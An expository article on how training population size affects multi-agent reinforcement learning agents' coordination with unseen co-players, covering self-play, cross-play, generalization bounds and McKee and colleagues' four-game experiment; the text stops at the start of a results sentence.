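# Training population size and performance with unseen co-players in multi-agent reinforcement learning

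## Training with copies, training with a population, and testing with unseen co-players

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent acts, collects rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Because the other agents' actions also affect those rewards, what an agent learns depends on whom it learns with. The most convenient method is to train an agent with copies of itself, which has produced superhuman players of Go and poker. In cooperative games, this method tends to produce agents that do well with their copies but badly with people or with programs from separate training runs. A popular remedy is to train an agent with a larger population of different co-players (other agents or people acting in the same game), in the hope that it will cope better with new ones. This works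 in some cases but makes no visible difference in others.

### Games, policies and returns

The standard model is the Markov game. At each step the game is in some state, every player sees part of that state and picks an action, and the state and the combined actions then fix each player's reward and the odds of every possible next state. In notation close to that of McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, a game with n players is

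M = ⟨S, O, A₁…Aₙ, T, r₁…rₙ⟩

where S is the set of states, O gives each player's view of a state, Aᵢ is the set of actions open to player i, T gives the probabilities of the next state, and rᵢ is player i's reward.

A policy, πᵢ(aᵢ | oᵢ), gives the probability that player i takes each action aᵢ when it observes oᵢ. The return is the sum of a player's rewards over an episode (one play of the game), usually with a discount γ per step so that later rewards count for less. Training changes the policy to raise the expected return. But player i's expected return depends on all n players' policies, so how good a policy is depends on who else is playing.

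Games differ in how the players' rewards relate. In a common-payoff game, everyone receives the same reward. In a competitive game, one side's gain is the other's loss, as in Capture the Flag, which McKee and colleagues ran with two teams of two. In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly align and partly conflict. Their example is HarvestPatch, where six players pick apples that regrow only if other apples nearby remain unpicked. Each player gains in the short run by picking greedily, but the group does better if everyone holds back.

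### Who fills the other seats

In self-play, every player in an episode is a copy of the learning agent. *Quantifying Interaction Level Between Agents Helps Cost-efficient Generalization in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes a common method in which the co-players run a saved snapshot of the learner, called a checkpoint, and switch to a newer one each time the learner saves.

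Population play trains N policies in parallel from different random starting points and draws the players for each episode from that pool. McKee and colleagues draw all the players at random with replacement, so in a two-player game a policy meets its own copy in one episode out of N on average. Chen and colleagues draw the co-players only from the other N − 1 policies. The difference affects small pools: with N = 2, an agent spends half its time in self-play under McKee and colleagues' scheme, but has the same partner throughout training under Chen and colleagues' scheme.

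In best-response training, the designer first produces a pool of policies and freezes it, then trains one new agent with co-players drawn from the pool. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* that frozen co-players are in effect part of the environment, so the task becomes an ordinary single-agent learning problem. In fictitious co-play, a widely used version, the pool contains self-play agents and earlier, weaker checkpoints of the same agents.

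The size of the pool, N, is separate from the number of players in an episode, n. In HarvestPatch with N = 1, all six players are copies of a single policy. In a two-player game with N = 8, the two players are drawn from a pool of eight policies. Hui, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games*, varied n and N separately. They ran one card game with two players and with five, and compared pools of 2, 5, 8 and 15 policies in the five-player version.

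### Two robots in a corridor

Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, give the example of robots that avoid collisions by swerving left, swerving right or slowing down. Suppose two of them approach each other in a corridor. They pass equally well if both swerve to their own left or both swerve to their own right, but they collide if one swerves left and the other right. A payoff matrix from Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, fits this example. Each cell gives the payoff that both robots receive.

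| | Left | Right | Slow down |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| Right | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| Slow down | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Keeping left and keeping right are conventions, meaning ways to cooperate that are equally good but incompatible. Self-play settles on one of them by chance. Suppose that partway through training, the policy and its copy each swerve left with probability p, swerve right with probability q, and otherwise slow down. Swerving left then earns an average of 2p − 2q + (1 − p − q), or 1 + p − 3q, while slowing down earns 1 whatever the copy does. Once random drift has made left more than three times as likely as right, left is the best action. Further training makes it even more likely, and the run ends with both robots always going left for a return of 2. A run with different random numbers can end with both always going right.

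Each run looks like a success on its own. But a robot from a left run and a robot from a right run collide every time, for −2, and if half the runs go each way the average over many pairings is 0. Two robots that always slowed down would have scored 1, with each other or with anybody else. (Two-player games of pure competition largely escape this problem. Treutlein and colleagues note that all optimal policies in such games are interchangeable, at least against optimal opponents, so it makes no difference which one a run finds.)

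Training against a pool gives a different result if the pool contains both conventions. When a third robot trains against one frozen left robot and one frozen right robot, swerving either way earns 0 on average and slowing down earns 1, so the third robot learns to slow down. But two self-play robots picked at random will share a convention half of the time, and the third robot will then copy it. Population play gives even less assurance of having both conventions, because its members learn together and can all settle on left, however many there are.

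### Overcooked and Hanabi

Research in this area often uses two cooperative games. In one of them, Overcooked, players control cooks in a small grid-shaped kitchen. They carry three onions or tomatoes to a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it on a plate and deliver it. Every delivery gives all players the same reward. Some kitchens are roomy, while others are so cramped or divided that the cooks must constantly work around each other.

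Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which two to five players try to stack cards of five colours in order from one to five, for a maximum score of 25. Players see everyone's cards except their own. They can use a limited supply of hints to tell a teammate which cards have a given colour or rank, and three wrong plays end the game. Because a hint carries so little information, good teams use conventions that give it extra meaning.

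The corridor problem is severe in Hanabi. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained twelve agents with a strong self-play method, varying the random seed (the number that starts the random number generator) and the network design. The agents averaged 23.97 points with the partner they had trained with and 2.52 with agents from the other runs. In one pair, an agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner from another run took the hint to mean "play your second card".

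The evidence from Overcooked is less clear-cut. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, trained ten self-play agents per layout and paired agents from different runs. In the Cramped Room layout, agents scored 259 with their copies and 257 with each other. In Counter Circuit, they scored 163 and 59. A clash of conventions would explain that drop, but so would agents getting stuck in states they had never seen, which a partner could cause by timing its moves slightly differently or leaving a plate on an unusual counter.

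To separate the two explanations, Gessler and colleagues kept training in pure self-play but started episodes from states collected when agents from different runs played together. No agent trained with a partner from another run, so agents from different runs could not form a shared convention. Cross-run scores in Counter Circuit rose from 59 to 140, and in a layout called Forced Coordination the gap between own-run and cross-run scores shrank from 61 points to 8. They conclude that unfamiliar states account for most of the difficulty in Overcooked. That seems right for Forced Coordination but too strong for Coordination Ring, where 71 points of the original 118-point gap remained. A larger population could help by exposing an agent to rival conventions or by exposing it to more states.

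### Testing with unseen co-players

An unseen co-player is one whose policy the agent never encountered in training. Cooperating with one, without further training before the test, is called zero-shot coordination. Hu and colleagues introduced the term and framed the problem as one for designers who agree on a learning algorithm in advance but cannot agree on the policies it will produce.

The test that takes the least effort is cross-play, in which the experimenter runs one algorithm several times with different seeds and pairs the resulting agents. McKee and colleagues use a similar procedure for populations. They put one agent from population A into a HarvestPatch game with five from population B and record the reward of the agent from A. Hu and colleagues defend cross-play as an easy proxy for testing cooperation with people, arguing that agents which cannot cooperate with other runs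 of their own algorithm are unlikely to cooperate with people.

A high cross-play score between runs of one algorithm does not guarantee a high score with other partners, because the runs may all have learned the same conventions, which other partners do not share. The self-play bot that Hu and colleagues gave to human players scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in seed, and 9.15 with the humans. The gap was larger for Off-Belief Learning, whose runs all converge on nearly the same policy. In this method, an agent treats its partner's past moves as if a random player had made them. *Any-Play* (Lucas and Allen, 2022) reports that Off-Belief Learning agents scored 24.2 in Hanabi with other runs of the same method and 5.2 with agents from other methods.

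A small gap between self-play and cross-play can also come from a training setting unrelated to partner variety. Forkel and colleagues got nearly perfect cross-play between seeds in Hanabi by raising the entropy coefficient, which sets the size of a bonus for keeping action choices random during training. In another cooperative game, Yokai, a bonus large enough to make every run agree produced extremely poor play, so a small gap is a good result only if both scores are high.

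Seed-to-seed tests pair agents trained with the same code, but independent teams would also write their own code. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this matters, using 22 implementations of Other-Play. This method, from Hu and colleagues, pairs an agent with randomly relabelled versions of itself so that it cannot rely on arbitrary choices such as left over right. Among the 11 implementations that played competently, agents averaged 4.89 with partners from the same implementation and 4.85 with partners from different ones. Differences in code therefore look like less of a worry than before, but the study covered one algorithm in one game (Yokai again), so it would be rash to assume the same for population methods.

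Cross-play between algorithms is a harder test. Lucas and Allen paired 128 Hanabi agents from nine algorithms, with 2,500 games per pairing, and found only a weak correlation (0.24) between an algorithm's cross-play with itself and its cross-play with the others. Nine algorithms are a small sample for a correlation, but the result suggests that one test cannot replace the other. The weakness of cross-play between algorithms is that scores depend on the choice of partners. Scores from different partner pools are not comparable, and a pool full of related methods favours agents of the same family. Of the 104 agents that Lucas and Allen took from earlier work, 74 shared one training technique. They also report scores against only the algorithms not designed for coordination with strangers. Hui and colleagues object that even these partners cannot represent every possible stranger.

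The remaining option is to test with a fixed panel of held-out agents, or with people. Many designers ultimately care about how agents play with people, but trials with people are expensive, hard to repeat and often small. Hu and colleagues, for example, had twenty volunteers from a board-game club each play one game with each of two bots. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built a substitute for human partners in Hanabi, a panel of agents modelled on a large set of human games. They host the panel but do not release it, which keeps other researchers from training against it. Such a panel makes results comparable across papers, but it samples only the players in its data. An imitation of a person also may not adjust to an unfamiliar partner the way the person would.

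### Where the question comes from

In 2017, Lanctot and colleagues trained pairs of agents side by side in small grid worlds, then swapped partners between runs and measured the share of reward lost. In laser tag, the loss was 34% on one map and 72% on another. In games about gathering apples and reaching a destination, it was 0.3% and 2.2%, respectively. They wrote that these losses were smaller presumably because the games did not require coordination. In 2019, Carroll and colleagues paired self-play agents with people in Overcooked.

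As a remedy, Lanctot and colleagues also trained agents against mixtures of policies arranged in levels, from a random player upward, which resembles training with a population. On the map with the 72% loss, three levels reduced the loss to 25%, five to 16% and ten to 15%. More co-players helped, but the gains shrank quickly. Each added level also brought a more sophisticated co-player, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the number of co-players. Hu and colleagues tried training a population of agents in Hanabi but did not get high cross-play scores.

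Chen and colleagues propose that the benefit of training with a population depends on how strongly the players affect one another. On a motorway, a self-driving car mostly keeps its lane, so practice with many kinds of drivers adds little. At a roundabout, each car's path depends on what the others do, so such practice should help more. This is plausible and fits the contrast between laser tag and apple gathering, but Hanabi is also highly interactive, and training with a population did not solve the problem there. It therefore remains unclear whether raising N improves an agent's results with unseen co-players, and why it would do so only in some games.

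## Theory: why more training partners should help, and what must hold for it

Training with more partners should help for much the same reason that a larger sample helps an opinion survey. A designer wants an agent that does well on average with everyone it might meet, but can train it with only some of them. The more partners the designer samples, the closer the agent's average training score should be to its average score with strangers. Learning theory expresses this relationship as a formula, which helps explain why the benefit could differ between games. However, multi-agent training often violates the formula's assumptions.

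### From a sample of partners to all partners

Let J(π, ρ) be the expected return of policy π with partner ρ, and suppose that the partners an agent may meet follow a probability distribution D. The designer would like to maximise

J(π) = E[J(π, ρ)], with ρ drawn from D,

but cannot train with everyone in D. Best-response training instead maximises an average over K partners drawn from D:

Ĵ(π) = (1/K) · [J(π, ρ₁) + … + J(π, ρ_K)]

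*Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (Rahman, Cui and Stone, 2023) and *POPGEN* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) both state the objective this way, with K as the size of the frozen pool. The formula describes population play only loosely, because there the partners keep changing while the agent learns.

To see how far Ĵ(π) can lie from J(π), start with a policy that someone fixed before drawing the partners. Its K returns are independent random numbers. If they all lie in an interval of width R, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded random numbers, gives

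P(|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2Kε²/R²)

Training does not fix the policy first, however. It picks the policy that did best with these particular partners, and that policy may have been lucky. The usual repair is to require that the inequality hold at once for every policy that training could have produced. If there are |F| of these, forming a finite class F, the chance that at least one has a gap of ε or more is at most |F| times as large. Setting 2|F|·exp(−2Kε²/R²) equal to a small failure probability δ and solving for ε shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy in F satisfies

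|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ R·√( ln(2|F|/δ) / (2K) )

R is now the widest range of returns across partners for any policy in F. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2019) state the same result for training episodes in *On the Generalization Gap in Reparameterizable Reinforcement Learning*, and the version above replaces episodes with partners. The result also implies that the policy with the best training average falls short of the best policy in F by at most twice the right-hand side.

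The bound is proportional to R/√K, so halving it takes four times as many training partners. R is small in games where the choice of partner hardly affects returns. If changing the partner moves any policy's return by at most 2 points out of 100, the gap cannot exceed 2 points even with a single training partner, so adding more can reduce it by at most 2 points.

The formula is much less useful for choosing a value of K. With 1,000 policies in F and δ = 0.05, it gives 0.81R for 8 partners, 0.58R for 16 and 0.23R for 100. For five or fewer partners, it exceeds R, the largest possible gap. A neural network with 100,000 weights of 32 bits each could in principle represent 2 to the power of 3.2 million policies, and the formula would fall below R only with about 1.1 million or more partners.

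PAC-Bayes bounds avoid counting policies. They replace ln|F| with a measure of how far training has moved the agent from its starting point. Parekh and Losey (2022), in *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans*, derived such a bound for a robot that learns a compact description of each co-player. With costs scaled from 0 to 1, the robot's average cost with new co-players exceeds its average cost with the N it trained with by at most

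√( (KL + ln(2√N/δ)) / (2N) )

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. They tested this in a simulated pursuit game around a circle, where each evader moved by its own step size between rounds. They trained pursuers with 10, 20, 30 or 40 evaders and then ran them against 1,000 evaders from the same distribution. The measured cost stayed under the bound, and both fell as the number of training evaders grew. This supports the survey argument in a simple setting, although the bound is loose. Even if KL were zero, with δ = 0.05 it would allow a gap of 0.49 for 10 evaders and 0.26 for 40.

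Bounds of this type can be closer to measured performance. *PAC-Bayes Control* (2018) trained on a sample of environments with obstacles instead of a sample of co-players. With 100 environments, its bound guaranteed a success rate of at least 82.2%, and the measured rate was about 91.3%.

### What the guarantee does not cover

All of these results are upper bounds on the gap, so a large bound at K = 1 does not imply a large gap. A designer could add partners and see no improvement because the gap was already small.

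They also assume that test partners come from the same distribution as training partners. Wang and colleagues divide the gap between training and test scores into an intrinsic error, caused by the finite sample, and an external error, caused by the difference between the training and test distributions. Raising K by adding partners from the same source reduces the intrinsic error but not the external error.

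Researchers often break this assumption on purpose when they test agents with unseen partners. *CooT* (2025) compared how training and test partners acted in 10,000 random states of Overcooked's Coordination Ring layout. The average Jensen–Shannon divergence, another measure of how much two distributions differ, was 0.33 between the two groups and 0.30 between a random policy and the test partners. The training partners therefore acted slightly less like the test partners than a random policy did. Agents trained to respond to one group earned low returns when paired with partners from the other.

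Some theory covers cases outside the training distribution, but it needs assumptions about how those cases differ. The guarantee in *PAC-Bayes Control* extends to test distributions within a small, stated distance of the training distribution. *Generalization in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (2022) bounds the loss when a team reuses its policy with agents whose capabilities were not seen in training, assuming that capabilities affect rewards and transitions roughly linearly. Neither assumption fits an unseen co-player with an incompatible convention very well.

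The partners must also be independent draws. Agents that learn together in one population are not independent, so eight of them may provide much less information than eight separate training runs. Cross-play creates a separate problem, because a best-response agent trains with self-play agents but then meets another best-response agent, which may behave unlike any of its training partners.

Finally, the formula covers only the gap between two scores, not how high either score is. The corridor robot that always slows down has no gap, but it scores lower than two robots that share a convention.

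### An illustration with four conventions

We can calculate the level as well as the gap in a small invented example. Suppose a game has four equally good conventions, and a quarter of all partners follow each one. The players repeat the same round many times, and the agent earns 1 in each round where it matches its partner's convention and 0 otherwise. The agent has a memory, so it can recognise a convention it met in training within a few rounds, few enough to ignore, and then match it. It cannot match a convention it never met.

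The probability that a training partner does not use a given convention is 0.75, so the probability that none of K independent partners uses it is 0.75^K. The agent therefore matches a share 1 − 0.75^K of strangers, as in the first row of the table. Each of the other rows changes one assumption.

| Training partners (K) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score of an agent that can match any convention it has met | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
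| Its score if only 5% of the reward depends on matching | 0.963 | 0.972 | 0.984 | 0.995 | 0.999 |
| Score of an agent that must choose before seeing its partner | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Chance that the pool contains a given rare convention, if 90% of training runs share another one | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.42 |

In the first row, the second partner adds 0.19 to the score and the ninth adds 0.025. When only 5% of the reward depends on matching, increasing K from 1 to 8 adds about 0.03 instead of 0.65, a gain that the noise of a normal experiment could easily hide. McKee and colleagues found both patterns. In two games, performance jumped between one policy and two and then rose more slowly, and in two others population size had no effect. A single mechanism could produce both results, as it does in this example, but the example doesn't establish that it did so in their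 experiments.

In the last row, training runs no longer find all the conventions equally often. Suppose that 90% of runs end in one convention and the other three share the remaining 10% equally. A pool of eight partners then has only a 24% chance of containing a given rare convention, and a 90% chance would take 68 partners. If strangers still follow the four conventions equally often, the agent with eight training partners matches 43% of them instead of 90%. But if the experimenter draws the test partners from the same uneven training runs, the agent matches 92% of them, and the test doesn't reveal the problem.

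In one of Teiletche and colleagues' test games, which is close to this example, two agents must meet at one of four equally valid landmarks. An agent trained with a pool of self-play agents from independent seeds earned 0.00 with its worst held-out partner, averaged over five runs, and adding earlier checkpoints to the pool did not change this. That would happen if there was a landmark that the seeds rarely settled on, but also if the agent never learned to adjust to its partner.

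### Coverage, inference and habits

The first row of the table relies on coverage: a larger pool is more likely to contain the convention a stranger follows. This argument also requires the agent to recognise its partner's convention, which it has to learn in training. An agent with only one training partner has no partners to tell apart. When two partners require different responses, an agent that remembers what its partner did can earn more reward than one that ignores it. A larger pool can therefore encourage the agent to learn to infer its partner's type.

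In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) give evidence for this pressure in a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. They trained agents against random opponents, each defined by five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Without being told whom they faced, the agents learned to work out an opponent's strategy during an episode and shift to the best response.

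In another experiment, each agent played half its episodes against another learning agent, and the learning agents came to cooperate with each other. They defected if the researchers removed the pool of random opponents, or kept the pool but told agents at the start who their opponent was. Revealing the opponent doesn't change coverage, which suggests that cooperation depended on inference. The experiment doesn't show whether raising K from 2 to 8 has the same effect, because the researchers drew opponents from a continuous range and did not vary the number of opponents.

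A varied pool also does not guarantee that the agent will adapt. According to *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026), a single agent trained with a whole pool tends to learn one static, general-purpose policy. This makes sense when a compromise such as slowing down gets nearly as much reward as adapting and is easier to learn. In *On the Interplay of Training Population Diversity, Theory of Mind, and Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) built a pool for Overcooked with more behavioural diversity than earlier methods had reached, but agents trained with it coordinated worse with unseen partners. Pools that helped the agent learn to infer its partner's behaviour were more useful than pools that were merely diverse.

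Inference also works only if strangers share some structure with the training partners, as they do when everybody follows one of four conventions. *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (2022) contains a simple game in which inference fails. Both players pick 0 or 1 at each of H steps, and the agent earns a reward only if it matches the co-player's final pick. The co-player follows a fixed string of picks, and all 2^H strings are equally likely. With H = 20 there are about a million. An agent that trains with 1,000 co-players can memorise their strings, identify nearly all of them from the first 19 picks and match the final one. With a stranger it is right half the time, however many partners it trained with, because the first 19 picks carry no information about the twentieth.

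A larger pool may also help by removing habits that only work with one partner. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues, 2026) focuses on free-riding, in which one agent leaves hard work to the other. Free-riding can be a stable outcome of joint training because the other agent makes up for it, but it fails with an unfamiliar partner who expects help. Training with partners of varying diligence should make free-riding less rewarding.

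Adding training partners discourages a habit only if some of them do not reward it. In the Overcooked tests by Teiletche and colleagues, training with pools of self-play agents did not teach agents to do the first part of the job. With held-out partners, they put an average of 0.0 onions per episode into the pot and spent most of their effort on later steps such as scooping and serving soup.

Qu and colleagues argue that population methods need careful design and offer only limited guarantees. They propose training with one partner while preparing for unfavourable changes in its behaviour. If x is the partner's actual mix of actions, the agent maximises

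min over p of { E_p[payoff] + (1/τ)·KL(p, x) }

Here p is an imagined mix of actions, chosen to hurt the agent, and the KL term penalizes large departures from x. A higher τ weakens this penalty and makes the agent more cautious. For a class of two-player games, they prove that a high enough τ rules out any equilibrium with more than a given amount of free-riding.

In the corridor, this can replace a second training partner. Suppose that the only partner goes left 99% of the time and right 1% of the time. Going left earns an average of 1.96 and slowing down earns 1, so an ordinary learner goes left. Under the formula above, slowing down becomes the better choice once τ exceeds about 1.45. But if the partner never goes right, the KL term is infinite for any p that includes going right, and no value of τ prepares the agent for it. The method softens habits without supplying conventions that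 are missing from training. (In practice Qu and colleagues also reward randomness, which keeps rare actions from disappearing altogether.)

The difference between these mechanisms matters most for an agent that must commit before it sees what its partner does. In the four-convention game, such an agent learns the most common convention in its pool and matches a quarter of strangers, whatever K is. Its training score is 1 with one partner, averages 0.625 with two and approaches 0.25 as the pool grows. The gap between its training score and its score with strangers therefore shrinks from 0.75 towards zero, as the bound requires, but only because the training score falls.

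This result holds only if the conventions are equally common and there is no safe compromise. If one convention were more common among strangers, a larger sample would help the agent find it. If the game had an option like slowing down, a varied pool could teach the agent to take it. Either effect might explain a result from Hui and colleagues, who used a one-round game in which each player picks one of 50 actions without seeing the other's choice. With a population of two, agents from separate runs scored far lower together than in self-play, but with Hui and colleagues' own method, scores between runs rose markedly as the population grew. The agents cannot have improved by recognising their partners, because the game ends before they see anything their partners do.

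### Two meanings of interaction

Chen and colleagues propose that larger populations help most in highly interactive games. "Highly interactive" can mean that a co-player changes how much reward the agent gets, or that it changes what the agent should do. A co-player that changes what the agent should do also changes its reward, but a co-player can also change only the reward.

Take two salespeople who split a pooled commission. A lazy colleague can cost the other a lot of money, but selling as much as possible is still the best policy with any colleague. In the simplest case,

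J(π, ρ) = a(π) + b(ρ)

where a depends only on the agent's policy and b only on the partner's. Every partner then ranks the agent's policies in the same order, so one training partner is enough to find the best policy. The range R may still be large, and the bound then allows a large gap, because a single partner may be unusually good or bad. Adding partners makes the training score a better forecast of the score with strangers, but the agent itself does not improve.

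The potential benefit of adapting to partners is

V = E[ max over π of J(π, ρ) ] − max over π of E[ J(π, ρ) ]

where π ranges over policies that do not adjust to the partner. The first term is the average return of an agent that knows each partner in advance and picks the best policy for it. The second is the return of the best single policy for everyone. V is zero for the salespeople. It is 0.75 in the four-convention game, about 0.04 when only 5% of the reward depends on matching, and 1 in a corridor where half the robots go left and half go right.

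V can never exceed R, because no policy's return with one partner is more than R above its average. A small R therefore means there is little to gain from adapting, but a large R does not guarantee a large gain. This distinction matters when using a measure of interaction to predict the benefit of larger populations. Chen and colleagues' Level of Influence, the mutual information between an agent's reward and its co-player's policy, directly tracks how much the partner affects reward, but only indirectly tracks how much the agent can gain by adapting.

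Rahman and colleagues make the second meaning precise by defining a coverage set, which is a set of policies that contains a best response to every possible partner. It is a minimum coverage set if removing any policy would leave some partner without a best response. If one policy is best with everyone, the minimum coverage set has one member, however many kinds of partner exist. In the four-convention game, it has four members. For a single meeting in the corridor, it has three: going left, going right, and slowing down, which is best with partners who are about equally likely to go either way.

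On this account, a designer should aim for a pool whose partners together require every response in the minimum coverage set, and additional partners who require the same responses are redundant. Rahman and colleagues note that pools built from random seeds are not guaranteed to cover the whole set. Their method searches for a fixed number of the set's members and may miss others, and nobody knows the full set for a game like Hanabi. The agent still has to infer which response its partner requires.

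### Cycles in competitive games

In two-player games of pure competition, a population protects against a different problem. An agent that only learns to beat its latest opponent can keep cycling through the same strategies forever. This can happen when strategies form a non-transitive cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, where paper beats rock, scissors beat paper and rock beats scissors. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) represent a game as a spinning top, whose height is skill and whose width is how many strategies of similar skill beat one another in cycles. They argue that games such as Go and StarCraft II are widest at middling skill and narrow towards the top, where few strategies still form cycles.

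Suppose a game has weak and strong versions of rock, paper and scissors, and every strong version beats every weak one. An agent trained only against weak rock can win with weak paper. Its successor can beat weak paper with weak scissors, and the next can return to weak rock. An agent that has to beat all three weak versions at once must play a strong one.

The general argument relies on dividing strategies into layers, where every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one. If the training population contains a complete layer, any new strategy that beats the whole population must come from a higher layer. A strategy from the same layer is already in the population and cannot beat itself, and a strategy from a lower layer loses to every strategy in the complete layer. The population size that guarantees progress therefore depends on how many strategies are in the layer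 that training has to get past.

Real games do not divide this neatly, so Czarnecki and colleagues group strategies using Nash equilibria. They find a mix of strategies that no opponent can beat on average, set aside the strategies in it as the top group, and repeat with the rest. They prove a similar guarantee for these groups. In their simulations, learning reached the top once the population exceeded a critical size. Two artificial games behaved differently. A population brings no such advantage in the game with differences in skill but no cycles, and the game made up entirely of cycles has no higher level to reach.

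The guarantee is enough for progress but often impossible to obtain. Czarnecki and colleagues show that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies, far more than any population could hold. In *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021) applied a simplified model of training to human chess strategies and concluded that training strong agents for games like chess requires large and diverse populations.

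These results apply to symmetric two-player zero-sum games. They do not carry over to Overcooked or Hanabi, where there is no opponent and greater skill does not make up for a mismatch with an unfamiliar partner's conventions. Capture the Flag with two players per side combines both cases, since teammates must coordinate with each other to beat the opposing team.

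## One experiment in four games: where population size mattered and where it did not

In a 2022 study, McKee and colleagues trained populations of one, two, four and eight agents in four games, then tested the agents with co-players from other populations. Larger populations did better in Overcooked and Capture the Flag, but not in HarvestPatch or a traffic game. The comparison is useful because the learning algorithm and population sizes were the same in every game. But there were only four games, and they differ in many ways besides how strongly the players affect each other.

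### The four games

All four games take place on a grid, and each player sees only the part of it nearby.

In HarvestPatch, the six-player apple-picking game, apples grow in patches and are worth 1 point each. On each step, a picked apple has a 2.5% chance of growing back if at least three apples remain in its patch, 0.5% if two remain and 0.1% if one remains. Once a player takes the last apple, the patch stays empty for the rest of the 1,000-step episode. Players can also fire a beam that removes another player for 50 steps. Removing a player earns no points but leaves fewer players competing for apples.

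In Traffic Navigation, eight players travel to goals at the edge of the grid. A player earns 1 point for reaching its goal and then gets a new goal. It loses 1 point in any collision, whoever caused it. Some levels are wide open, while others have narrow passages that only a few players can use at once. *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) used an earlier version of the game with ten players and a penalty of 5 points per collision. Agents from separate training runs learned to keep to different sides of the road, and agents from incompatible runs did worse together than with their training partners.

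The Overcooked version has two cooks in a randomly generated kitchen, four to nine cells long on each side. Both cooks receive 20 points for each tomato soup delivered within 540 steps. Putting a tomato in a pot earns a bonus of 1 point, to help agents learn the early parts of the task.

In Capture the Flag, two teams of two try to carry the other team's flag to their own base. A capture counts only if the team's own flag is at its base. A player who takes three hits from an opponent's beam is out for 20 steps. The player who makes a capture earns 6 points and the teammate earns 5. Players also earn smaller rewards for hitting opponents, picking up the enemy flag and returning their own. The team with more captures after 2,400 steps wins.

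### How the training and tests worked

McKee and colleagues trained five populations of each size in each game, except in Overcooked, where they trained 20 of each size. In Capture the Flag they also trained populations of 16 agents. Each population practised on a single level. The first populations of one, two, four and eight agents used the same level, as did the second populations, and so on, so no population size had an easier set of levels.

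The test was cross-play between two populations, on a level where both had trained. The agent under test had five co-players from the other population in HarvestPatch, seven in Traffic Navigation and one in Overcooked. In Capture the Flag, a team of two agents from one population played a team of two from the other, so the test in that game covered unseen opponents but not unseen teammates.

The co-players all came from the populations being compared. They had learned with the same algorithm, and most of the population sizes were larger than one. An agent from a population of eight might therefore score well partly because it suits partners trained this way. The same agents might not do well with partners trained by other algorithms, since Lucas and Allen found only a weak correlation between the two kinds of cross-play in Hanabi.

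Within each game, every agent trained for the same number of steps regardless of population size: 3 billion in Overcooked and Capture the Flag, 1 billion in HarvestPatch and 500 million in Traffic Navigation. Eight agents in Overcooked therefore needed 24 billion steps in total, against 3 billion for one self-play agent. Equal training per agent is a sensible way to test whether varied partners make an agent better, but it leaves open whether the extra computing would have helped more as longer training for one agent. McKee and colleagues trained until rewards levelled off, so longer self-play might have changed little, but settling this requires experiments with a fixed total amount of computing, which other researchers have run.

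### Measuring how differently the agents act

A larger population can only help if its members behave differently. To check this, McKee and colleagues introduced expected action variation, a measure from 0 to 1 that works in any game where players choose from a list of actions. The calculation has four steps:

1. Run episodes with every population under comparison and draw a pool of states from them at random.
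2. Let each agent choose an action many times in each state, and record how often it picks each action.
3. For each pair of agents in a population, find the total variation distance between their choices in each state. This is half the sum of the absolute differences between their action probabilities.
4. Average over all states and all pairs.

As a formula, with πᵢ(a | s) for the probability that agent i picks action a in state s, this is

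EAV = average over pairs (i, j) and states s of ½ · Σₐ | πᵢ(a | s) − πⱼ(a | s) |

(The published pseudocode omits the ½, but the measure would then run from 0 to 2. *HyperMARL* (2024) gives the standard definition of the distance, with the ½.)

Two invented agents in HarvestPatch can move forward, turn or stay still. The table gives their probabilities for these actions in that order.

| State | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Distance |
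| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open ground ahead | 0.9, 0.1, 0 | 0.8, 0.2, 0 | 0.1 |
| Another player in the way | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Last apple of a patch ahead | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 1 |

The expected action variation of this pair is (0.1 + 0.5 + 1)/3, or 0.53. With more agents, the calculation averages over every pair, so a population of four gives six distances in each state.

McKee and colleagues describe the result as the probability that two random members choose different actions in the same state. This description is exact if at least one member always makes the same choice in that state, as in the last row. Otherwise the true probability is higher. In the second row, the agents match only when both move forward, so they differ 75% of the time. Over the three rows, they differ 67% of the time.

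Expected action variation rose with population size in all four games:

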